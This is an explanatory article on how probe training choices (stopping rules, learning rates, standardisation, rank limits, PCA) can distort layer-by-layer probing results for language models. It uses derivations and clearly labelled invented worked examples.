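# How early stopping and probe rank can distort layer-by-layer probing results

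## What does a layer-wise probing study measure?

Layer-wise probing is a method for studying what information a trained neural network holds and at which layers. A researcher feeds inputs to the network, records the activity of every layer, and trains a small classifier on each layer's recordings to predict some property of the input, such as the grammatical class of a word. The researcher then scores each classifier on inputs it was not trained on. Researchers plot these scores against depth and interpret the curve as showing where the network holds information about that property.

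The curve also depends on how the researcher trained the classifiers, especially when training stopped and how many dimensions of the activity each classifier could use. Either choice can help the classifiers at some layers more than at others, which changes the curve even though the network is the same.

### One probe for every layer

A language model represents each word, or fragment of a word, as a vector, which is a list of several hundred or more numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (twelve in BERT Base, a Google model from 2018), and each layer computes new vectors, called its activations, from the ones below. For example, "walk" starts from the same word vector in "they walk home" and "a long walk". The two vectors differ higher up the stack because each layer mixes in information from neighbouring words, and the difference may be enough to tell the verb from the noun.

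A probe tests whether it is. The probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property from the network's frozen activations: the researcher trains the probe and leaves the network alone. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used among others the linear form

softmax(A h + b)

where h is the activation vector of one word, A is a matrix with one row for each of 45 tags, b adds a constant for each tag, and the softmax function turns the 45 results into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b so that the correct tags get high probability. The researcher then tags held-out sentences, notes the accuracy, moves to the next layer and starts again with a fresh probe. The accuracies from bottom to top form the layer profile.

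Fitting a linear probe at every layer goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They worked on image classifiers and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. Hewitt and Liang credit two other groups with independently introducing the idea in language processing the same year. In the image network ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 99 per cent of validation images at the input and 31 per cent at the last block listed, and the error fell at nearly every step between.

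That fall looks odd at first. A deeper layer computes its activations from a shallower one, so it cannot contain more information about the image; this is the data processing inequality of information theory. Alain and Bengio's answer was that a probe registers how usable the information is. A linear probe can only draw flat boundaries between classes, and deeper layers arrange the classes so that flat boundaries work. The name for this quantity here is accessibility: how easily a given kind of probe can extract a property, as distinct from whether the information is present. (Word-by-word probing adds a complication. The vector at one position can gain information as depth increases, because layers bring it in from other positions, so a rising part-of-speech profile may reflect new information, better arrangement, or both.)

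Alain and Bengio treat each probe as the best linear classifier that the layer allows. This is reasonable in principle, because fitting a linear probe has no false minima where training could get stuck. In practice they were less strict. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they stopped probe training early by watching a validation set of 10,000 images. Some layers of their larger networks had millions of features, so they pooled the features in ResNet-50 and kept a random subset in Inception v3. They advised readers who wanted intuition about a model not to worry much about how close a probe came to the optimum. That advice is sound for a drop in error from 99 to 31 per cent, but less safe when a conclusion rests on a difference of one or two points between neighbouring layers.

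### From a profile to a claim about location

The best-known claim of this kind comes from Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. They probed BERT for eight linguistic tasks and concluded that it handles language in roughly the order of a traditional processing pipeline, starting with parts of speech, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles, and then coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, trained part-of-speech probes at every layer of seven models in six African languages and placed word-level syntax in the middle-to-last layers. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, studied 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B and found that probes could read inflection, such as past tense or plural, at nearly every depth. *Parts-of-Speech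 as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) reports part-of-speech probe scores for all layers of a language model, and *Every Part Has Its Role* (2026) uses such probes to compare models before and after further training.

To get from a curve to a location, a study has to reduce the curve to a layer number. Write S(ℓ) for the probe's score at layer ℓ. The common summaries are:

- Peak layer: the ℓ at which S(ℓ) is highest.
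- Onset layer: the smallest ℓ for which S(ℓ), S(ℓ+1), …, S(ℓ+r−1) all exceed a threshold τ, where r is the required run of layers.
- Centre of gravity: Σ ℓ·w(ℓ) / Σ w(ℓ), the average layer number, where the weight w(ℓ) is the layer's score or a weight that the probe learns.

Tenney and colleagues trained a probe on a weighted blend of all layers, with the weights learned during training. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the gain in score from adding that layer. The two methods gave a similar order of tasks but different depths. For many tasks in the 24-layer BERT-large, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. The estimated depth of a task therefore depends on the summary method, even when the probe settings stay the same.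 For parts of speech, later layers could also add little to the score, because 89 per cent of the tags were already correct at layer 0, where the word vectors contain no context.

The peak is the simplest of these summaries and a poor guide to where information first appears. A layer can score highest merely because it has kept everything that earlier layers built up and added a sliver of its own. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore looked at the gain over the previous layer, S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1), and at a stricter version that gives the probe both layers at once:

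gain(ℓ) = Acc([ℓ; ℓ−1]) − Acc(ℓ−1)

The stricter version credits a layer with new information even if it has dropped some of the old. Kunz and Kuhlmann applied both to seven BERT models in different languages. On words that need context because their tag differs from their usual one, the German model peaked at layer 11 but made its largest gain at layer 1. Averaged over the seven models, the peak fell at layer 6.1 and the largest gain at layer 1.3. They add that both results varied considerably between models, and that information can bypass layers through skip connections, which would weaken any measure based on gains between successive layers.

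Noise can also distort a peak's height and location. The highest of many noisy scores is too high on average because it was selected for being the highest, an effect called selection optimism. The layer that produced it may also be arbitrary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a near-flat profile for one of five probed properties, with layers across the whole network within one standard deviation of the top score, and does not interpret that property's peak as evidence about depth.

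In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) preferred the onset for this reason when they probed a 48-block network that predicts protein structures. They set τ at each layer by retraining the probe a hundred times on shuffled labels, and they required scores above τ at five consecutive layers. They needed that many because the scores of neighbouring layers rise and fall together. On synthetic curves with a weak signal that began at stage 20, a three-layer rule put the onset at stage 1. On the real network, the probe's scores exceeded τ from the first block for every group of proteins, so the onset could not distinguish the groups.

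*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) uses a simpler rule, which places the onset at the first of two consecutive sampled depths that both have an AUROC of at least 0.65. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. The probes predicted whether a model's repeated answers to a question would disagree. For factual questions, most onsets came at 5 per cent of depth. In 9 of 11 such cases, a word-count model given only the question did at least as well as the probe at its onset, so the early onset may reflect the wording of the question rather than the network's processing of it.

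### What goes into the score

An identity from information theory shows how the network and the probe jointly produce the score. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, derive it in a few lines. Let T be the correct tag and R the activations at some layer. Let p(T|R) be the true distribution of tags given the activations, and q(T|R) the distribution that the probe outputs. Probe training minimises the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(T|R) over examples, written H(p,q). The uncertainty about the tag that remains once the activations are known is

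H(T|R) = −E[log p(T|R)]

Multiplying and dividing by q inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

H(T|R) = −E[log q(T|R)] − E[log (p(T|R) / q(T|R))] = H(p,q) − KL(p‖q)

The mutual information between tag and activations is, by definition, I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R). Substituting and rearranging gives

H(p,q) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the activations. It depends only on the labelled data, so it is the same for every layer. I(T;R) is the amount of information the activations contain about the tag, which depends on the layer but not on the probe. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero for a perfect probe and positive otherwise. The loss alone therefore can't show whether a low value comes from informative activations or from a probe that has fitted the task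 well.

The divergence depends on both the layer and the probe settings. A probe setting is any choice in fitting the probe, such as the stopping rule, the rank (the number of independent directions in the activations that a linear probe can use), the penalty on large weights, the learning rate, or the scaling of inputs. Suppose the tags have one bit of uncertainty. Layer a provides 0.8 bits of information about them and its probe has a divergence of 0.1, so the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.3. Layer b provides 0.9 bits, but its probe stopped training too soon and has a divergence of 0.3, so the loss is 0.4. Layer b therefore looks worse even though it has more information. Training its probe until the divergence is also 0.1 would reduce its loss to 0.2.

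Part of the divergence may be what a study is meant to measure. If the question is how accessible the tags are to a linear probe, the shortfall of the best possible linear probe is part of the result, and only the extra shortfall from incomplete training is an artefact. A cap on rank is less clear-cut because it changes which probes are possible. Zhu and Rudzicz note that neither the mutual information nor the divergence is tractable for real activations, so researchers cannot resolve this by computing the terms separately.

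### When a probe setting distorts the comparison

Call the two layers a and b again, and change the probe setting from s to s′. H(T) and both mutual-information terms stay put, so the difference in loss between the layers changes by

[KL(a,s′) − KL(a,s)] − [KL(b,s′) − KL(b,s)]

If the new setting changes both layers' scores by the same amount, this quantity is zero and the comparison between them still holds. Otherwise, there is a setting-by-layer interaction, meaning that changing the probe setting alters scores by different amounts at different layers. This interaction is the confound that matters when comparing layers. The table gives invented accuracies, in per cent, for a four-layer network. Setting A is the starting point, and each other column shows a possible effect of changing it.

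| Invented scores | A: starting point | B: equal loss | C: gap shrinks | D: peak moves | E: order reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 80 | 75 | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| Layer 2 | 90 | 85 | 89 | 89 | 88 |
| Layer 3 | 94 | 89 | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| Layer 4 | 88 | 83 | 86 | 82 | 76 |
| Peak layer | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| First layer above 86 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre of gravity | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 2.49 |

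Setting B lowers every score by five points, so the differences between layers stay the same. In C, layer 3 still leads layer 2, but by one point instead of four, and another random seed could erase that lead. In D, the peak moves to layer 2. In E, the peak doesn't move, but layers 1 and 4 swap ranks, so reporting only the peak would hide this change.

An equal loss at every layer doesn't affect comparisons between layers, but it can change the onset, the first layer where the curve crosses a fixed threshold. Under setting B, the onset moves from layer 2 to layer 3 because the curve drops while the threshold stays at 86. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues likewise note that a weaker signal crosses a fixed threshold later even when it begins at the same layer. In the results of Ghosh and colleagues, one model's probe for school arithmetic problems peaked at an AUROC of 0.676, so a uniform loss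 of 0.03 would have left it with no onset. The centre of gravity has the opposite problem when its weights are raw accuracies, because it changes too little. The accuracies are all fairly high, so the average stays near the middle of the network, and in the table it barely changes when the peak moves.

Whether a change is equal across layers also depends on the metric. A layer with 97 per cent probe accuracy has less room to improve than one with 80 per cent, so a change that is the same at every layer in cross-entropy can differ between layers in accuracy, and vice versa.

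### Control tasks and selectivity

Probes can also score well by memorising words. "The" is nearly always a determiner, and a probe that recognises "the" in the activations can tag it correctly without any sign that the network represents grammatical class. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to expose this. A control task has randomly assigned labels that a probe can solve only by memorising. For part-of-speech tagging they drew one random tag for each distinct word and kept it for every occurrence: "walk" might become an adjective, "the" a plural noun, wherever they appear and whatever the context. They drew the tags in their natural proportions, so that the control task would have about the same mix of labels as the real one. Selectivity is then

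selectivity(ℓ) = accuracy on the real task(ℓ) − accuracy on the control task(ℓ)

A linear probe on one layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent layers, reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on real tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy, as ELMo's two layers did.

Selectivity still depends on probe settings. Zhu and Rudzicz write it in cross-entropy, as the control loss minus the real loss, and this still contains the difference between two divergences, one for each task. The divergences cancel only if the probe fits both tasks equally well, which a probe that stops early may not do. Zhu and Rudzicz also treat the control labels as independent of the activations, but a probe that gets 71 per cent of them right on held-out text would be hard to explain if they were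 independent. Each word always gets the same random tag, and the activations carry the word's identity. How easily a probe can recover that identity changes with depth. In most of the models that Li and Subramani probed, accuracy at recovering a word's base form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell in later layers. A deeper layer can therefore gain selectivity because words are harder to recognise there, even if it represents parts of speech no better.

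## Why can one stopping rule treat two layers differently?

Researchers usually train the probes at every layer with the same stopping rule, but a probe learns faster from activations that vary more, and the amount of variation changes with depth. The same rule can therefore end training close to the best fit at one layer and far from it at another, so two probes with identical settings end up with different divergences.

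### Stopping rules in use

A step is one update of the probe's weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. Probing studies end training in four main ways:

- Fixed length: training runs for a set number of steps or epochs. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained a probe on each layer of the language model OLMo-2 1B for 50 epochs, with no other stopping criterion.
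- Patience: training ends once the validation loss has gone a set number of epochs, called the patience, without improving.
- Learning-rate decay: the researcher shrinks the steps over time, on a schedule or whenever the validation loss stalls, and stops when they have become very small.
- Solver limits: logistic-regression software stops when the gradient, the slope of the training loss, falls below a tolerance, or when it reaches a cap on iterations.

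All of these stopping rules except a strict tolerance can end training before convergence. Training for a fixed length includes no check for convergence. Patience is meant to stop training when the probe begins to overfit, but it can also stop training when improvement is merely slow. Learning-rate decay flattens the loss by shrinking the steps, whether or not the weights have converged.

Johny and Sankoorikal (2026), in *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, trained probes on models of EEG (brain-wave) recordings. In a search with validation-based stopping, every configuration they selected stopped before the 500-epoch limit, but they warn that this does not establish convergence. They then fitted logistic regressions and required every component of the gradient to fall below 0.00001, a condition that all 840 fits met.

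### How gradient descent fits a linear probe

Least squares, where the probe predicts a number instead of a class, has an exact solution at every step. Let X be the matrix of activations at one layer, with a row for each of n examples and each column centred on zero. Let y be the target and w the probe's weights. Gradient descent on the loss ‖y − Xw‖²/2n starts from w = 0 and repeats

w(t) = w(t−1) + η Xᵀ(y − Xw(t−1))/n

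where η is the learning rate. The calculation becomes simple along the principal directions of the activations, which are the eigenvectors of XᵀX/n. Each has an eigenvalue λ, the variance of the activations along that direction. If c(t) is the part of the weights along one such direction and c* is its value in the full solution, the update is

c(t) = c(t−1) + ηλ(c* − c(t−1))

Each step closes a fraction ηλ of the remaining gap. After t steps the gap has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^t of its original size, so the probe has fitted the share

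c(t)/c* = 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t

If one direction has a hundredth of another's variance, its weight takes about a hundred times as many steps to reach the same share of its final value. Raising the learning rate η helps only up to a point, because the weights diverge if ηλ exceeds 2, where λ is the largest variance in any direction. The highest-variance direction therefore limits how fast the probe can learn the low-variance ones.

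Stopping early has much the same effect as ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Ridge adds α‖w‖² to the mean squared error and fits the share λ/(λ + α) in each direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compared the two methods in the limit of infinitely small steps, where gradient descent fits the share 1 − exp(−ηtλ). Setting α = 1/(ηt) brings the two shares close, though no single penalty makes them equal in every direction. In low-variance directions, both are then approximately ηtλ. Ali and colleagues proved that, with this penalty, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the ridge weights, at every stopping time and for any set of features.

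They also give the penalty for ordinary, finite steps that reproduces early stopping exactly. Provided that ηλ is below 1 in every direction, the weights after t steps solve a penalised problem in which a direction of variance λ has its own penalty:

λ / ((1 − ηλ)^(−t) − 1)

With η = 0.1 and t = 100, this comes to 0.095 for a direction of variance 0.01, close to the approximation 1/(ηt) = 0.1. For a direction of variance 1, it is about 0.00003. Stopping at step 100 in effect applies a heavy penalty to the low-variance direction and almost none to the high-variance one.

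### Two layers with the same information

Suppose feature 1 accounts for 80 per cent of a target's variance and an independent feature 2 accounts for the other 20 per cent, with no noise. Layer A contains both features with variance 1. Layer B contains the same two features, but feature 1 has variance 0.01, so its values are a tenth as large. Multiplying feature 1 by ten would turn layer B into layer A, so the two layers contain the same information, and a linear probe can in principle predict the target perfectly from either.

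The score is R², the proportion of the target's variance that the probe explains. If a direction accounts for a proportion p of that variance, then after t steps it still contributes p(1 − ηλ)^(2t) to the error, so

R² = 1 − Σ p(1 − ηλ)^(2t)

With a learning rate of 0.1:

| Steps | Share of feature 1 fitted, layer A | Share of feature 1 fitted, layer B | R², layer A | R², layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
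| 10 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who stopped training the probes at step 100 would report that most of the information is missing from layer B. By step 5,000, the difference between the layers is gone, although neither layer has changed.

Patience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose training stops at the first step that lowers the mean squared error by less than 0.002. Training on layer A then stops after 23 steps with an R² of 0.99, and training on layer B stops after 22 steps with an R² of 0.23. The layer B probe learns feature 2 quickly, after which the loss falls too slowly to meet the threshold. Software often has no such threshold, but noise in the validation loss can also hide slow progress.

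Learning-rate decay can make the shortfall permanent. When the learning rate changes over time, the sum of the learning rates over all steps replaces ηt. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves every 100 steps, that sum never exceeds 20, so the R² of layer B never exceeds 0.46 however long training continues, even though the loss curve would look converged.

A loose solver tolerance can also stop training too early along narrow directions. The size of the gradient along a direction is λ times the weight's distance from the solution, so a narrow direction produces a small gradient even when that distance is large. With a tolerance as strict as Johny and Sankoorikal's, this makes no practical difference to the example.

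### From R² to accuracy

Most probes predict classes, and early stopping affects accuracy differently from R². If a probe predicts only whether the target is positive, uses a single direction and has fitted a tenth of the solution, every score is a tenth of its full size but has the right sign, so accuracy is unaffected. The same holds when a probe has fitted all directions to the same degree. If both features had variance 0.01, the probe's R² after 100 steps would be only 0.18, but its accuracy would be 100 per cent. Cross-entropy would still be higher than for a fully fitted probe, because the predicted probabilities would be too close to one half.

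Accuracy falls when the probe has learned some directions and not others. In layer B after 100 steps, the prediction depends mostly on feature 2, which accounts for only a fifth of the target. If both features follow a normal distribution, the sign of the prediction is correct 71 per cent of the time after 100 steps and 93 per cent after 1,000. In layer A, it is almost always correct by step 100. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from unequal variances within a layer. The layer's overall scale matters mainly because it determines how many directions the probe learns before it stops.

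A logistic probe has no formula as simple as the one for least squares, but its first training step shows the same tendency. With two equally common classes and weights at zero, the gradient points along the difference between the classes' average activations, so a probe stopped almost immediately is a classifier based on class averages. Further training corrects for the features' unequal variances and correlations, which can rotate the decision boundary a long way.

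### What Adam changes and what standardising repairs

Many probing studies use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. At first, every weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate η per step, even if its gradient is small. Feature 1 has a gradient ten times smaller in layer B than in layer A and needs a weight ten times larger (8.9 against 0.89), so plain gradient descent takes a hundred times as many steps to learn it in layer B. Adam corrects for the smaller gradient, but the weight still has to move ten times as far. At η = 0.001, this takes roughly 900 steps in layer A and 9,000 in layer B.

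Johny and Sankoorikal show how badly a fixed recipe like this can under-train a probe. They tested a claim that a little extra training improves the features an EEG model called BIOT provides for detecting seizures. After 10 epochs of AdamW, a variant of Adam, the probe on the further-trained model beat the probe on the original by 9.2 AUROC points (on a scale of 0 to 100) on recordings from 14 patients. They then tuned every probe with the same search over 30 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with up to 500 epochs and validation-based stopping. The original model's score rose from 51.3 to 73.6, and the further-trained model's lead shrank to 1.7 points.

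Feature size was probably a large part of the cause. On standardised features, the original 10-epoch recipe also gave a lead of 1.7 points. In another comparison, on two test patients, a randomly initialised BIOT beat the pretrained one by 35.8 points under the fixed recipe and by 11.4 after tuning. Random features were 3.5 to 11 times larger than pretrained ones. These experiments compare versions of a model, not layers, and the search changed several probe settings at once, so they don't isolate the effect of stopping. The 9.2-point lead was uncertain, since its interval includes zero once Johny and Sankoorikal allow for overlapping training sets.

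Standardising means subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both calculated on the training set. It turns layer B into layer A. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) standardised each layer separately after noticing that feature variances differed substantially between layers, which could make comparisons across layers less reliable. They also chose each probe's learning rate on validation data, from a range of 0.0001 to 0.5. They point out that standardising cannot change whether two classes are linearly separable, because a linear probe with a bias term can undo the rescaling.

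Standardising the inputs also helps when a solver trains probes to convergence with a fixed penalty, as the comparison with ridge regression suggests. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses logistic-regression probes at 36 layers and standardises their inputs because the penalty affects dimensions of different variance unequally.

Correlated features remain a problem even after standardisation. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.99, their principal directions are their sum, with variance 1.99, and their difference, with variance 0.01 (each scaled to unit length). If the property depends on the difference, the relevant direction is as narrow as the one in layer B, and after 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 the probe has again fitted only a tenth of the solution. Adam doesn't fix this, because it rescales individual weights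 and the difference involves two of them. Whitening would fix it by rescaling the principal directions themselves, but it requires a good estimate of every narrow direction, which is hard to get from a few hundred examples.

### How activations change with depth

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which tends to grow. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports the growth in this vector's norm, or length, over the analysed layers of three language models. Reblitz-Richardson measured root-mean-square activation, a typical size per coordinate, in OLMo-2 1B during early pre-training. This activation rose from about 0.13 in early layers to about 1.0 in late layers and 1.66 at the last layer. The table's last column squares the growth, which gives the increase in variance if every direction grew equally.

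| Model | Growth in activation size with depth | Implied growth in variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4.3 times | 18 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 4.4 times | 19 times |
| OLMo-2 1B | about 8 times | about 60 times |

On that assumption, gradient descent on raw activations would need 18 times as many steps at the shallow end of GPT-2 small as at the deep end. A fixed number of steps would then favour the deeper layers and could make the layer profile rise more with depth. *Transforming Rank* (2026) finds that the residual stream grows faster in trained networks than in untrained ones, with the growth concentrated in the final blocks. But norms don't grow with depth in every model. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) found similar norms throughout BERT but drastic changes across the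 layers of XLNet. Such changes also distort learned layer weights.

But norm is only a rough guide to variance. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that a few very large activations can dominate the norm while staying nearly constant across inputs, so they contribute little variance. They still affect training if the researcher doesn't centre the activations. A coordinate that stays near 50 adds about 2,500 to the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n. Gradient descent then diverges unless the learning rate is below about 0.0008, and the probe has to learn every other direction at that same low rate.

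Layers can also differ in how their variance is distributed across directions. In *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), the variance of a standard network spread over more directions in the late layers, but that of a redesigned network did not. Equalising the overall scale of the layers would not remove such a difference between them. This limited what Reblitz-Richardson could conclude from measuring how much random noise a probe could tolerate. Late layers tolerated up to 14.7 times as much noise as early ones on raw activations, but only about twice as much after each layer was rescaled to the same root-mean-square size. Reblitz-Richardson does not treat the remaining factor of two as a real difference in robustness, because the layers may still differ in how their variance is distributed.

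Scale differences don't always affect accuracy. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that probes on raw activations and probes on activations rescaled to length one had closely matching accuracies for every concept tested. The least-squares example predicts this for a change of overall scale. But rescaling each vector to length one doesn't equalise the variances of different directions, so we can't infer much from this result about that more harmful kind of difference. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for morally loaded words averaged about 95 per cent accuracy, and accuracy was uniformly high across layers, despite the eightfold difference in scale and the fixed 50 epochs. On a task that easy, a probe may do well using only the directions it learns first.

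### When stopping early helps

Training every probe to convergence would remove differences due to learning speed, but the probes can then overfit. The temporal-preference study had 600 prompts and 2,560 dimensions per layer. With more dimensions than examples, a linear probe can generally fit any labels on its training set, including random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that measurements from such a probe would be meaningless.

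The formula that Ali and colleagues derive for the expected error of the weights has one term that shrinks with training and one that grows. Rewritten for the error of the predictions on the training inputs, it is

error = Σ p(1 − g)² + (σ²/n) Σ g²

where g is the share 1 − (1 − ηλ)^t that the probe has fitted in a direction and σ² is the variance of the noise in the targets. The first sum is signal that the probe has not yet learned. The second is noise that it has learned by mistake: each fully fitted direction costs σ²/n, whether or not it is useful.

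To see both effects, add noise of variance 1 to the target in the earlier example, and give each layer 300 more directions of variance 0.01 that have nothing to do with the target. With 500 training examples and the same learning rate, the expected errors are:

| Steps | Error, layer A | Error, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.66 |
| 850 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A probe that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. After 5,000 steps the two layers have equal error again, but only because both probes have fitted a lot of noise. In layer A the useful features have far more variance than the useless ones, so stopping at step 100 captures the signal and avoids nearly all the noise. In layer B, feature 1 has as little variance as the useless directions, so the probe learns them all at the same speed. Stopping after roughly 850 steps gives layer B its lowest error,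 0.35.

Standardising makes the two layers identical by enlarging the useless directions along with feature 1. Neither probe can then get below an error of 0.38, whereas layer A's probe reached 0.01 on raw activations. Although the two layers contain the same information, layer A's original advantage reflects a real difference in how accessible that information is to this kind of probe with 500 examples.

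Stopping on validation loss works better here than training both probes for the same number of steps, because it can end training before step 100 in layer A and near step 850 in layer B. It works only if the patience is long enough to get through the slow stretch in layer B, which begins after about 20 steps, when the probe has learned little besides feature 2.

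## Why can one projection rank treat two layers differently?

Researchers often limit how many dimensions of the activations a probe can use, and they usually set the same limit at every layer. Some layers spread a property over more directions than others, so the same limit can reduce the probe's performance slightly at one layer and substantially at another. The size of the reduction depends on where in the probe the limit applies.

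### Four restrictions that go by the same name

Papers use "rank", "dimension" and "projection size" for four different restrictions. Write h for the activation vector and r for the limit:

- Factored weights: writing the weight matrix of the linear probe softmax(Ah + b) as A = LR, where R has r rows and L has r columns, makes the probe compute r numbers from h and base every class score on them.
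- Structural projection: a matrix B turns each word's vector into k numbers, and the distance between two words' results predicts how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical tree. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, introduced this probe, and its limit is k.
- PCA reduction: the researcher keeps the r directions in which the activations vary most, discards the rest, and trains an ordinary probe on what is left.
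- Narrow hidden layer: a nonlinear probe computes W₂ ReLU(W₁h), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If W₁ has r rows, the probe can use only r directions of h, although it can combine them in ways that a linear probe cannot.

PCA reduction is the only restriction that picks its directions without using the labels. With the others, training searches for the directions that best predict the labels.

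Narrowing a probe's hidden layer limits both the number of directions it can use and the complexity of its decision boundary. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, wanted to count directions without also testing the classifier's power, so they trained a projection to a small number of dimensions together with a nonlinear probe that read the result.

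### When a rank limit does nothing

A limit on learned rank has no effect if the task cannot use more directions than the limit allows. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is true, has a single weight vector. Its rank is already 1, so capping the rank of its weights cannot change the layer profile.

With K classes, A has K rows, so its rank cannot exceed K. The useful maximum is K − 1, because adding the same number to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) uses this fact to show that two directions are enough for a three-way classifier. For the 45 part-of-speech tags, the useful maximum is 44, so a linear probe with a rank cap of 64 can make exactly the same predictions as one with no cap.

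Many tasks need far fewer directions than this maximum. Two dimensions can separate any number of classes if the classes sit around a circle, because each class can then have the highest score in its own part of the circle. How far a probe's rank can go below K − 1 depends on how a layer arranges the classes, so it can differ between layers.

Reducing the activations with PCA can change the result even for a yes-or-no property, because it removes information from the probe's input. A study that reports a "rank-10 probe" for such a property has probably either reduced the activations to ten dimensions or used a probe with ten hidden units.

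### A rank limit that reverses two layers

Suppose the target has four independent parts of equal variance. For part of speech, the parts might be distinctions such as noun against verb or singular against plural. A linear probe on layer A can explain 0.9 of the variance in each of two parts and 0.1 in each of the other two. A linear probe on layer B can explain 0.6 in each of the four. Suppose also that each part has its own direction in the activations, uncorrelated with the others, and that there is enough data to fit these directions exactly.

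A probe of rank r does best by using its r directions on the parts it can predict best. Its R² over the whole target is then

R²(r) = (sum of the r largest proportions) / 4

| Rank | R², layer A | R², layer B | Higher layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.15 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.30 | A |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.45 | A |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |

At rank 2, layer A appears to represent the target better, scoring 0.45 to layer B's 0.30. At rank 4, layer B scores higher, 0.60 to 0.50. Both results are correct, because layer A makes half of the target very easy to predict, while layer B makes all of it moderately easy. A low rank limit favours the layer whose signal is concentrated in a few parts, so the choice of rank partly determines what the probe measures.

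If both layers determined the target perfectly, a learned rank limit would affect them equally. Every part would have a proportion of 1, and R² would be r/4 at either layer. The number of dimensions over which a layer's activations vary would not matter, because the probe only has to output r combinations of the target's parts, and it could compute any of them exactly from either layer.

Early stopping separated two such layers because their variances differed, but the effect of a learned rank limit doesn't depend on variance. If a layer shrinks one direction to a tenth of its size, the probe can make the matching weight ten times larger and keep the same rank. This holds only if training converges and there is no penalty on large weights. Training the factors L and R by gradient descent from small starting values tends to learn strong components before weak ones, so a probe that stops early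 may not use all the directions its rank allows.

### PCA reduction keeps variance instead of signal

PCA reduction can produce different probing results for layers that contain the same information. The two layers from the early-stopping example, here called C and D, differ only in the variance of feature 1, which is 1 in layer C and 0.01 in layer D. Feature 1 accounts for 80 per cent of the target. In this version of the example, each layer also has ten added directions of variance 0.1 that are unrelated to the target.

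| Components kept | Variance kept, layer C | R², layer C | Variance kept, layer D | R², layer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 1.00 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 77% | 1.00 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 11 | 97% | 1.00 | 99.5% | 0.20 |
| 12 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |

In layer D, PCA keeps all ten irrelevant directions before it keeps feature 1. With 11 components, it retains a larger share of the variance in layer D than in layer C, but only a fifth of layer D's signal. A rank-1 probe trained to convergence on the full activations would reach an R² of 1.00 at both layers.

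Standardising the features first doesn't reliably solve this. All 12 features would have the same variance, so PCA would be no more likely to keep the useful ones than the others. Real activations are correlated, so PCA would keep the variation that many features share, whether or not it is useful.

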